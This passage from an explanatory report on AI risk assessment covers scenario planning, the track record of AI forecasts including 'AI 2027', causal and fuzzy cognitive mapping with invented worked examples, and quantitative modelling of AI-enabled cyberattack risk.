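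In the third transport workshop, 27 experts each chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure, with options ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later. After they saw several scenarios, the share of answers choosing the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share choosing the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that half the answers may still have favoured specific projects because flexibility is a disadvantage when something like a bridge needs repairing now.

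Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

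Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, measured players' choices, not just their opinions, in a business simulation that required them to abandon a strategy that had been working. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy, much as the transport experts who started out certain changed their views least. Because the game rewarded change, the experiment can't show whether scenarios also lead people to abandon strategies they should keep.

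The experiments provide some evidence that scenarios make people more willing to change course, but little evidence that they make people's confidence more accurate. None of the experiments tested people assessing the risks of AI.

### Testing plans without predicting

Scenario planners often answer the conjunction objection by saying that they are not predicting anything. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) describes the method as a way for company leaders to see how robust their strategies are. If a regulator discovers that hospital backups would fail in the previous section's open, slow future, it has found a real weakness even if that future is improbable. Better backups would also help if only two of that scenario's five steps came true.

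Scenarios without probabilities can support the choice of measures that are cheap or useful in most futures, but they are not enough when a measure helps in only one. Suppose a regulator is considering a ban on publishing certain model weights. The ban would cost $40 million in lost benefits and prevent a $400 million loss, but only in a future where AI development is open and fast. On average, the ban is worthwhile if that future has more than a 10% chance. The regulator needs an estimate of that chance to decide, and the scenarios don't provide one.

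It also fails when readers treat a scenario as a prediction, whatever its writers intended, as the transport experts may have done. A widely read scenario can also change the future it describes. In the RAND report, whose text was drafted by language models and checked by researchers, Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with Moore's law, an observation about chips that became a target for the whole industry. They argue that a forecast of rapid AI progress can likewise attract money and talent, and so speed up that progress.

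Some scenario writers do intend to predict. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe using their own scenario as a forecasting tool. They write a detailed story, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and adjust their expectations according to how fast events are moving. Anyone who uses a scenario this way should judge it by its accuracy.

### How AI forecasts have fared

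In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

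Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of his panel, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

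Some forecasts were closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, one group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The same group's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters in the survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, but the best score was 81%. Todd notes that he and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

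Sarma and colleagues point out that benchmark scores can rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure, because developers train towards popular tests and test questions leak into training data. This can't explain the forecasting errors about revenue or open mathematical problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

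Todd traces his early errors to early 2025, when it was uncertain whether progress would continue at the previous year's faster rate or return to the older, slower one. He often forecast something halfway between, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He had also given too little weight to further acceleration.

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can check a forecaster's record on the arrival of AGI, because it hasn't arrived, and that accuracy on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. Researchers have rarely reproduced the most influential forecasting models or tested them under other assumptions. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment much more dependable than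 predictions of a particular year, which suggests that analysts should use those trends to describe a scenario's driving forces and treat its dates as tentative.

### Scoring "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is unusually easy to score because Kokotajlo and his co-authors put so many dates and numbers in it. Kokotajlo had some success with an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of his co-authors, likens that scenario to a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed.

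| Subject | In the "AI 2027" story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
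| Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the story's pace. They averaged within categories, such as revenue and computing power, and then across them, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace, and they did not want it to dominate. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

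The AI Futures Project, the group that Kokotajlo founded, scored the story again in August 2026 and put progress at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. It had dropped some older predictions, including those on benchmarks for mid-2025, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60% it would do so in early 2028.

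These scores come from the scenario's own writers. Todd, who had no part in the story, cites their estimate and calls the story one of the most accurate forecasts. He adds that it described the date its writers considered most likely, which was earlier than their median. A speed multiplier also works only if events follow the story's path, faster or slower. That holds for revenue, which ran ahead of the story, but not for China, where the AI Futures Project counts the predicted consolidation as a miss. The story's account of how quickly AI improves therefore deserves more confidence than its account of how governments respond.

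### When every scenario is too slow

Testing a plan in several futures gives false confidence if those futures all contain the same mistake. Suppose a regulator wants a safeguard in place before AI agents can complete tasks that take a person 128 hours. Agents can currently complete one-hour tasks, and the safeguard takes 24 months to build. The regulator considers three futures, in which the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every eight, six or four months. Reaching 128 hours takes seven doublings, which is 56, 42 or 28 months, so the safeguard is ready in time in all three futures.

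If the length of tasks agents can complete actually doubles every three months, it reaches 128 hours after 21 months and the safeguard is three months late. The regulator could notice the problem after six months, when agents would manage four-hour tasks instead of the roughly 2.8-hour tasks expected in its fastest scenario. It would then have 15 months left but still need 18 months to build the safeguard.

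The three futures all assume that progress won't exceed a certain rate, even though they look varied. Todd's explanation of his errors suggests that this happens because people who are unsure which of two trends to expect settle somewhere in between. An analyst who used the median forecasts of 2025 as the fastest scenario in a set would have left out the actual progress on FrontierMath. Adding a scenario as aggressive as "AI 2027" would have covered much more of the actual outcomes, though even "AI 2027" predicted slower revenue growth than occurred.

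Errors at the slow end of a set of scenarios do less harm than errors at the fast end. The stalled future of Hobbs and colleagues was out of date by the end of 2026, and a planner could delete it and keep the others. When events move faster than the fastest scenario, the planner has to write new ones with less time to act on them. So it makes sense to include at least one future faster than most participants think likely. But rules brought in to prepare for very capable AI may burden developers for years before anyone needs them.

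Scenarios that all speed up every driving force together would share another mistake. AI capabilities have advanced faster than most forecasters expected, while the effects on employment have so far been as small as forecasters expected. A regulator needs at least one scenario in which AI is very capable but adoption is slow, and attackers may have the new tools before hospitals do.

### Measuring the variety in a set

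Analysts can check how varied a set of scenarios is before events reveal what it lacks. One simple way is to count the consistent futures that have no story. In the first British exercise, eight of the 13 had none, and the experts who voted for the other five did not have to say how the futures differed.

Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, generates scenarios from a model that the analyst writes. The model lists the facts that can change, the events that can change them and the conditions each event requires. The analyst also chooses the driving forces, and two stories count as the same scenario if they leave those forces in the same final states, even if their events differ. The program searches chains of events up to a set length and returns one scenario for each ending it can reach. It does not rank the endings by likelihood, so it does not favour familiar futures over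 strange ones.

In a simplified version of Shell's exercise, the two forces are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether the region is at war, which gives four possible endings. The analyst can add rules that must hold throughout a story. For example, if an embargo requires a united cartel, the program rejects any story in which the cartel splits while its embargo continues. Checking only the conditions at the start of each event would miss this contradiction, because the cartel was united when it imposed the embargo.

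Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on conflicts among six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs of countries could go to war or not, giving 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. Allowing at most five events, the program returned eight scenarios, and five different pairs went to war across them. Three wars broke out among the six countries over the next five years, and all three were among those five pairs. Five pairs picked at random would have had a 10 in 455 chance, or about 2%, of including all three. In a second test, on shipping routes, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the production stops of January 2024.

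These results are better than chance, but the researchers knew what had happened when they wrote the models. They took the starting conditions from 2021 data, but hindsight could still have influenced their decisions about which events were possible. The program also covers only the endings that its model allows, so it cannot make up for a driving force that an analyst leaves out, as workshop participants can too. A fairer test would be to write a model of AI development now, publish its scenarios, and compare them with events several years later.

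## Causal mapping: drawing how risks act on one another

Scenario analysis gives assessors a list of dangers for each future, but some of those dangers may cause or prevent others. In the electricity case of Darius and colleagues, for example, the buying rush and the rising prices reinforced each other. To find such effects, a group can draw a causal map, a diagram in which arrows show which events raise or lower others.

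### From a list of events to a map

The group starts by listing events relevant to an issue. Koessler and Schuett use the example of connecting renewable energy to a local electricity grid, where the events could include missed deadlines, a rise in energy prices and tenants not signing up. The group then sorts the events into clusters, such as suppliers, tenants and project management. A cluster with very few events may cover a subject that nobody in the group knows well, so the group may want to ask who else to invite.

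Next, the group draws an arrow wherever it thinks one event influences another, and gives each arrow a sign. A plus means the two events move in the same direction, and a minus means they move in opposite directions, if everything else stays the same. The sign doesn't show whether the effect is good, so if longer testing leads to fewer incidents, that arrow gets a minus.

Finally, the group looks for central events and feedback loops. Degree centrality, a simple measure of how central an event is, is the number of arrows going into and out of it. In the grid project, several risks led to higher project costs, so cost overruns became a major concern. A feedback loop is a closed path of causes. A loop with an even number of minus signs, including zero, is reinforcing and amplifies a change, while a loop with an odd number is balancing and dampens it. For example, if longer testing reduces incidents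 and developers respond to fewer incidents by testing less, the loop has one minus sign and is balancing.

Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies map how dangerous capabilities and tendencies affect one another. A company might otherwise overlook how a model's awareness of its own situation affects its tendency to seek power, and so test for the wrong things. They also suggest mapping how external audits affect competition between companies, for example to decide whether to announce an audit before or after it takes place. Software lets people contribute remotely and anonymously, which might help experts from rival companies work on the same map. The main difficulties they see are that leading the exercise takes some skill and that the map does not estimate likelihoods.

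### Trees, networks and control diagrams

Unlike a causal map, a fault tree cannot show feedback, but it is more exact about how causes combine. Its AND and OR branches show whether a harm requires all of its causes or just one, which two arrows into "incidents" on a causal map do not show.

Statisticians often use causal graphs without cycles, in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Excluding cycles makes it easier to estimate the effect of an intervention from data. These graphs can still represent feedback if each event is drawn once per period, so that competition this year shortens testing, which leads to incidents next year, which affect competition the year after. A map of five events over four years becomes a graph with 20 nodes.

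*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends both approaches for governing AI. It argues that regulators, many of whom now sort AI systems into fixed risk classes, should instead map how actors, incentives and feedback loops interact and look for places where a small intervention would have a large effect. It also recommends structural causal models, which attach equations to a causal graph, for stating assumptions and comparing the likely results of different interventions.

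A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of cutting its testing short, and a serious incident has a probability of 0.20 after short testing and 0.05 after full testing. The overall probability of an incident is

0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The network can also be used to reason from an effect back to its cause. If an incident happens, the probability that testing was short is 0.12 / 0.14, or about 86%. A causal map can't give probabilities in either direction, because its arrows describe how much one thing affects another, not how likely anything is. Cross-impact analysis does use probabilities, since experts estimate how each event would change the odds of the others, but Koessler and Schuett note that it establishes correlations, not causes.

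In system-theoretic process analysis, analysts draw who or what controls each part of a system, using arrows for commands and reports. They then work back from an unwanted outcome to the ways a control might not have its intended effect. A causal map might show "regulation" as a single event that lowers competition, whereas analysts using the system-theoretic method would ask whether the regulator receives incident reports in time and whether a developer could ignore its orders. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the British government's AI Security Institute, applies this kind of systems thinking to the loss of control over AI, starting from the principle that safety is a property of a whole system.

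### A worked example: the race to release

Suppose a regulator wants to know how competition between AI developers affects the number of incidents involving their models. Its assessors agree on five events and seven arrows between them. They measure each event in units of its typical yearly change, so a weight of −0.7 on the arrow from competition to testing time means that a one-unit rise in competition lowers testing time by 0.7 units. All the weights in this example are invented.

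| Arrow | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competition → testing time | −0.7 | Developers in a close race release sooner |
| Testing time → incidents | −0.6 | Longer testing finds more faults before release |
| Incidents → regulation | +0.8 | Public harm leads to new rules |
| Regulation → competition | −0.5 | Rules that bind everyone make rushing less profitable |
| Incidents → testing time | +0.4 | Developers test more after something goes wrong |
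| Competition → capability | +0.6 | Rivals spend more on stronger models |
| Capability → competition | +0.5 | Stronger models raise the value of leading |

Competition has the most arrows, with two in and two out. There are three loops. In the first, competition and capability reinforce each other. In the second, incidents lead to longer testing, which reduces incidents, so the loop is balancing. The third and longest loop runs from competition through testing time, incidents and regulation back to competition. It has three minus signs, so it is also balancing.

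To find the combined effect, the assessors write

x = Wx + s.

Here x is the list of changes in the five events, s is the list of pushes from outside the map, and W is a table of the weights, with a row for each event affected and a column for each cause. Once the system has come to rest, each event has changed by the outside push on it plus the changes in its causes, each multiplied by the weight of its arrow. For a one-unit push on competition, this gives five equations:

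competition = 1 − 0.5 × regulation + 0.5 × capability

testing time = −0.7 × competition + 0.4 × incidents

incidents = −0.6 × testing time

regulation = 0.8 × incidents

capability = 0.6 × competition

Substituting the second equation into the third gives incidents = 0.42 × competition − 0.24 × incidents, so incidents rise by 0.42 / 1.24, or about 0.339, for each unit of competition. Regulation then rises by about 0.271 and capability by 0.6. Putting these into the first equation gives

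competition = 1 − 0.135 × competition + 0.3 × competition,

so competition rises by about 1.197. Incidents rise by 0.339 × 1.197, or 0.405. The assessors can then delete arrows and solve the equations again.

| Map | Rise in competition | Rise in incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All seven arrows | 1.197 | 0.405 |
| Without regulation → competition | 1.429 | 0.484 |
| Without the capability loop | 0.881 | 0.298 |
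| Only the chain from competition to incidents | 1.000 | 0.420 |

The last row shows the result of following a tree-like path from competition to testing time to incidents and multiplying 0.7 by 0.6. It is very close to the answer for the whole map, but only because the reinforcing loop and the balancing loops nearly cancel out. The tree would have shown regulation only as something that happens after an incident, and it would have left out capability. An assessor using it would have missed that incidents rise about 19% more if regulation stops restraining competition, and about 26% less if something breaks the link between competition and capability. A regulator choosing between policies needs to know these differences as well as the total.

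The equations describe only the end state. If every arrow takes three months to act, the increase in incidents is 0.42 after six months and 0.445 after a year, then settles at around 0.405. A regulator that judged its new rules after a year would overestimate the long-run harm from competition.

A reinforcing loop on a causal map doesn't show that growth will be explosive. Each trip round the capability loop adds 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of the previous change, so the total, 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …, approaches 1.43 times the initial change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about the loop in which better AI makes AI research more productive, which leads to better AI. Limits on computing power, energy, data and experiments may slow that loop, and better performance on general tasks may not improve the tasks that hold research back.

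If the two capability arrows each had a weight of 1.1, though, every trip round the loop would add 121% of the previous change, and competition would grow without limit. The equations would still have a solution, in which incidents *fall* by about 4.5 units, but the system would never reach it. Before relying on a result, assessors should run the map forward step by step and check that its values settle.

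### Fuzzy cognitive maps

Real quantities can't grow without limit, and many events on a map, such as "loss of public trust", have no natural unit. The engineer Bart Kosko addressed both problems in the 1980s with fuzzy cognitive maps. Each event has a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present), and each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, give the rule for updating an event j from one step to the next:

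xⱼ(t + 1) = Φ(Σᵢ xᵢ(t) wᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from event i to event j. The rule adds up the influences on j and then applies Φ, a squashing function that turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Applying the rule repeatedly to every event shows whether the system settles at a fixed point, repeats the same states in a limit cycle, or never repeats itself.

An invented example shows how a cycle arises. Incidents and regulation are each either on or off. Competition is always strong and adds 0.5 to incidents, incidents raise regulation with a weight of +0.8, and regulation lowers incidents with a weight of −0.8. The squashing function turns any sum above zero into 1 and anything else into 0. The example starts with incidents and no regulation. At the next step both are on, because regulation was not yet in place to reduce incidents. Regulation then stops the incidents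 (0.5 − 0.8 is below zero). Without incidents, support for regulation disappears, so both are off. Competition then brings the incidents back, and the cycle repeats.

The result depends heavily on the squashing function. With the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the sum, the same two events and weights produce no cycle, and the values settle at about 0.51 for incidents and 0.60 for regulation. Anyone who uses a fuzzy map to forecast recurring waves should therefore check whether the waves still appear with a different curve.

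Supporters value fuzzy maps mainly because they can combine different kinds of information. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) proposes them for mapping routes to human-level AI because they can include experts' subjective judgements as well as technological and economic indicators. Koessler and Schuett mention them as a way to quantify a causal map, but add that people don't usually use the technique this way.

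### Maps of AI so far

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses a causal map to look for early warning signs, or canaries, of transformative AI, meaning advances that could change society in ways that are hard to reverse. Researchers ask experts to name milestones on the way to some event and to draw arrows showing which milestones make others possible. The researchers then pick out the milestones that many others depend on. A milestone can also be a canary if it lies on the only route to something important.

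Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. They drew the milestones from interviews with 25 experts, including computer scientists and neuroscientists, about what held back machine learning at the time, and identified three canaries. One was the ability to form abstract, separable representations of things, which they thought would support grammar and mathematical reasoning. The others were flexible memory and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as other people's intentions.

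Although the method relies on experts debating the arrows, Cremer and Whittlestone drew this map by themselves and called it "far from definitive". Their second illustration, on voter manipulation, gives experts a larger role, but they only described how it would work. Researchers would ask people who run online political campaigns what limits them. If the campaigners said that voters notice when they are talking to a bot, experts in machine learning and language development would map the advances that could make bots more convincing, and vote on any arrows they couldn't agree on.

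Cremer and Whittlestone raised several objections to their own method. A wrong map could draw attention to an unimportant area of research, and an accurate one could help AI developers advance faster by showing them what to work on. An early sign helps only if there is a delay before the later advances arrive. They replied that the realistic alternative is for scholars to make similar guesses individually and without structure, which should be wrong more often. That is plausible, but they proposed testing it by using the method and tracking its predictions.

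Some of that evidence now exists. AI systems can do advanced mathematics, which the map places after the ability to form abstract representations. Researchers could check whether the abilities appeared in the order the arrows imply. They would first have to agree on a test for each ability, and phrases such as "flexible memory" are open to many interpretations.

Losi (2023) mapped AI regulation to look for feedback loops. Koessler and Schuett describe one in which ineffective regulation reduces support for new regulation. The worked example has no such loop because it assumes that regulation always restrains competition. If early rules do little, incidents may continue while the public loses faith in regulators, and the balancing loop that kept incidents down in the example would weaken. The result would then be closer to the 0.484 in the second row of the table than to the 0.405 in the first.

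Panda and colleagues had language models draw maps from written text. The model lists the nouns in a text, keeps those that name something that can increase or decrease, and then checks each pair for a causal link. It must quote the passage that supports each arrow, and it chooses a weight according to the verb. The researchers tried this on a *Wall Street Journal* essay about AI by the former American diplomat Henry Kissinger and his co-authors. (Kosko had based the first published fuzzy cognitive map on a Kissinger article about peace in the Middle East.)

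Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a map with 15 events, which settled into a cycle of four steps. First, people use generative AI widely and knowledge grows. Next, leaders govern more ethically but new dangers appear. Then misinformation spreads while education improves and scientists make discoveries. Finally, people use AI widely again, this time without ethical leadership. Panda and colleagues interpret this as a prediction that generative AI will grow in waves. Kissinger and his co-authors never mention such a cycle in their essay, so the map shows a consequence of their claims that readers could easily miss, though it is only as reliable as those claims.

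To test the method, the researchers compared a machine-made map of a short passage on AI hallucination with one that a person made from the same text. The maps had different numbers of events and arrows but reached the same cycle of states. This is weak evidence that the method works in general, because the comparison covered only four events, which can each be on or off and so have just 16 possible states. The choice of model also changed the result. Given the same instructions and the full essay, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified 20 events and Gemini identified 15.

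Other recent work describes loops without calculating their effects. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes three. One begins when people promote AI as an objective solution to complex environmental problems, one when companies develop AI mainly for growth and profit, and one when AI makes misinformation cheap to produce and target. The study argues that single interventions often fail because of such loops. In the worked example, however, breaking the capability loop alone reduces the rise in incidents by about a quarter. Whether one measure is enough depends on the strength of the arrows, which a list of loops doesn't show.

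### Whether different groups draw the same map

According to *Systems Theoretic Techniques for Modeling, Control, and Decision Support* (2010), experts who map the same problem can choose different factors, signs and weights. A missing factor is probably the hardest difference to notice, because a map doesn't show what its makers left out.

Some researchers treat the differences as useful. Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann (2022), in *The importance of eliciting stakeholders’ system boundary perceptions for problem structuring*, studied Thamesmead, a London district undergoing large-scale redevelopment. They interviewed local organisations about its problems and held a workshop where participants agreed on one concern, how to maintain and improve the area's buildings, parks and waterways. The researchers, the housing association, and environmental and government bodies then each spent four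 to five hours mapping that concern, and the team made a map on residents' behalf from interviews and published work.

The team coloured each map by theme so that participants could see what other groups had focused on, then asked participants to vote on what to study further. The three researchers who sorted events into themes disagreed at first, because each divided some subjects more finely than others depending on their discipline. They discussed the cases until they reached a consensus.

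Pluchinotta and colleagues cite research in which people's maps of their local systems matched better when they met as a group. They also warn that people who name the same factor may disagree about what causes it. Meeting in person can bring out new information, as in Thamesmead, where problems of governance and maintenance came up in the first workshop but not in the earlier interviews. But people in a meeting may also defer to whoever is most senior or confident, and the final map would not show that they had.

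How a researcher asks for a map also changes the map. Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown's *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field* compares maps made by asking participants about every pair of events with maps they drew freely. The pairwise maps were more elaborate, but participants found the pairwise task harder and less engaging, and thought the resulting maps represented their views less well. The number of questions may be part of the reason, since asking about both directions of influence takes 20 questions for five events and 870 for 30.

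There are several ways to combine many maps into one. In Spekkink (2025), farmers, banks, nature organisations and officials took part in six workshops on the ecological quality of ditches, and the researchers merged the results into a single map. *An Empirical Comparison of Collective Causal Mapping Approaches* (Vo, Poole and Courtney, 2005) compared three approaches, including a joint workshop, and found that an aggregate map performed best at the group level. This gives an AI regulator a reason to have experts draw their maps separately before they meet.

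Merging maps can hide disagreement between experts. Panda and colleagues combine maps by taking a weighted average of each arrow, counting a missing arrow as zero. If two equally weighted experts give an arrow +0.6 and −0.6, the average is zero, and the merged map looks as if both thought there was no effect. Assessors can avoid this by recording how many people drew each arrow and with which sign.

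Researchers disagree about how to measure how similar two maps are. Hodgkinson criticised a study by Daniels and colleagues that compared maps by overall ratings of similarity, and argued that such comparisons need some elements that everyone shares. *On trees and triviality traps* replies that his alternative did not suit the study's questions. Two maps may differ mainly in wording if people choose their own events, but if everyone works from the same list, part of the similarity comes from the researcher who wrote it. Reported levels of agreement between maps are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which approach the researchers used.

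### Whether mapping improves judgement

In *Breaking the frame*, Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues (1999) tested whether drawing a causal map reduces framing bias. They gave management students a business decision described in either positive or negative terms. Some students drew a causal map before choosing and others drew one afterwards. Only those who mapped after choosing showed the bias. The researchers found the same pattern among senior managers, using a decision similar to one their organisation was facing.

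Wright and Goodwin (2002), in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to ‘think harder’*, objected that telling students to think harder also removed the bias. They added that experienced respondents didn't show the bias in the first place, and that the experiments left out important parts of real decisions, such as inventing new strategies. Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues (2002), in *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making*, responded that ample evidence supported both of their original claims. Using Wright and Goodwin's data, they argued that the decision tree approach proposed as an alternative was no simpler than mapping, failed to remove the bias and confused people.

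The two sides therefore disagree about whether experienced managers show the bias at all. Their dispute over students is narrower. Wright and Goodwin object that an easier method also works, which is compatible with mapping having worked. A risk assessor has to ask whether the arrows are right, because mapping might improve people's choices by making them slow down, even if every arrow were wrong.

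A later experiment, reported in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building* (McCardle‐Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, 2018), came closer to testing the map itself. Participants played a manager at the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine, and chose policies to improve its performance. A control group received the minutes of a meeting, a second group drew a map with signed loops, a third received a finished map, and a fourth received both the map and full information. The maps had no effect on how well participants understood the situation, how important they considered the critical facts, or how confident they were.

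The conference version of this experiment, *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, explains that the 93 business students worked alone and only imagined that they belonged to a group. So the experiment did not test the most common argument for mapping, that people with different knowledge learn from one another while arguing about the arrows. It does suggest that a company would gain little from circulating a finished map to staff who didn't help draw it.

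Experienced professionals may benefit a little more, at least if they first read about the problem in ordinary prose. In *Do Causal Loop Diagrams Stimulate the Use of Information and Systems Thinking?*, Veldhuis, Smits-Clijsen and colleagues gave 14 police and municipal staff a text and a diagram about youth crime, and asked them to think aloud about its causes and the effects of an intervention. Those who saw the diagram after the text mentioned more factors and reasoned more about the whole system than they had with the text alone. Those who saw the diagram first did not gain significantly from reading the text afterward. The study didn't show that the diagram alone was better than the text alone. With so few participants, it supports only a modest recommendation, such as sending a causal map with a written risk report rather than on its own.

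None of these experiments tested whether people who draw a map find real interactions that other assessors miss. Koessler and Schuett recommend the technique mainly for finding such interactions.

### Checking signs and weights

Assessors can begin by asking for the evidence behind each arrow, as Panda and colleagues require of their language models. A quotation proves only that someone made the claim, so assessors can then ask whether that person was in a position to know. Cremer and Whittlestone doubt that weights add much on very broad questions, where they might convey a false sense of certainty. They see more use for weights in narrow areas with more evidence.

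Few arrows on a map of AI risk are backed by good data, but assessors can find out which ones matter most by changing their weights one at a time. In the worked example, halving the effect of competition on testing time lowers the rise in incidents from 0.405 to 0.221, and halving the effect of testing on incidents lowers it to 0.242. Halving any of the other five weights changes the result by no more than about 15%. The regulator should therefore spend most of its research budget on studying these two effects.

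Getting an arrow's sign wrong can distort the result more than getting its weight wrong by half. The assessors assumed that developers test more after an incident, but testing time would fall if the staff who test new models also have to deal with the incident. Changing the arrow from incidents to testing from +0.4 to −0.4 turns a balancing loop into a reinforcing one, and incidents rise by 0.600 instead of 0.405. The regulator could settle the sign without modelling by requiring developers to report how long they tested each model, then comparing testing times for models released before and after an incident.

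## From causal pathways to numbers

To estimate how often harm will happen and how much it will cost, which a causal map doesn't do, assessors build a risk model. The model follows one pathway from hazard to harm and attaches a number to each step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), developed at the research organisation SaferAI, sets out six steps for doing this for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

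### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

The assessors begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, a scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. There are 560 possible combinations of five levels of attacker (from hobbyists to the most capable states), 16 sectors of the economy and seven types of attack. Murray and colleagues favoured combinations that have often happened and dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence networks. They also looked for attacks in which AI would make a noticeable difference. After several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts, they settled on nine scenarios.

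This differs from scenario analysis, in which assessors keep unlikely futures on purpose. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards familiar attacks but think it may be justified over a 12-month horizon, because wholly new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk in that time. A regulator that has already done a scenario analysis could reduce the bias by adding a pathway from the future that worries it most.

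In the second step, the assessors split each scenario into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They estimate actors and attempts separately because AI could draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster. To estimate the probability of success, they break an attempt into steps. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, and include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack.

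The third step is to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI. This baseline comes from historical rates and case studies, and an outside expert reviews it. The data are poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

Fourth, the assessors choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that they use to estimate each factor. Trials comparing people's performance with and without AI would be better evidence than benchmark scores, but they are expensive and apply only to the model tested. Murray and colleagues therefore used benchmarks, choosing two from more than 20 candidates. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws.

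In the last two steps, experts estimate how AI at each level of ability would change each factor, and a computer simulation combines their estimates.

### A worked sum

Suppose a scenario has three steps, and all the figures are invented. Without AI, 50 actors make four attempts a year, and the steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. A success costs the victim $2 million. The expected annual loss is

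50 × 4 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25) × $2 million = $20 million.

That is 200 attempts, of which 5%, or 10, succeed. The experts then estimate what would happen if the attackers had a particular AI model.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 13% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Probability of step 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 13% |
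| Probability of step 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Probability of step 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 13% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | 1 | 0% |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | $78 million | 3.9 | 100% |

The loss nearly quadruples even though no factor rises by more than half. An assessor who looked at each factor separately might have judged every change tolerable.

The last column shows each factor's share of the increase. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the share for attempts is log 1.5 / log 3.9, or about 30%. Murray and colleagues do the same with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. In a model of this form, Shapley values give the same shares as the logarithms.

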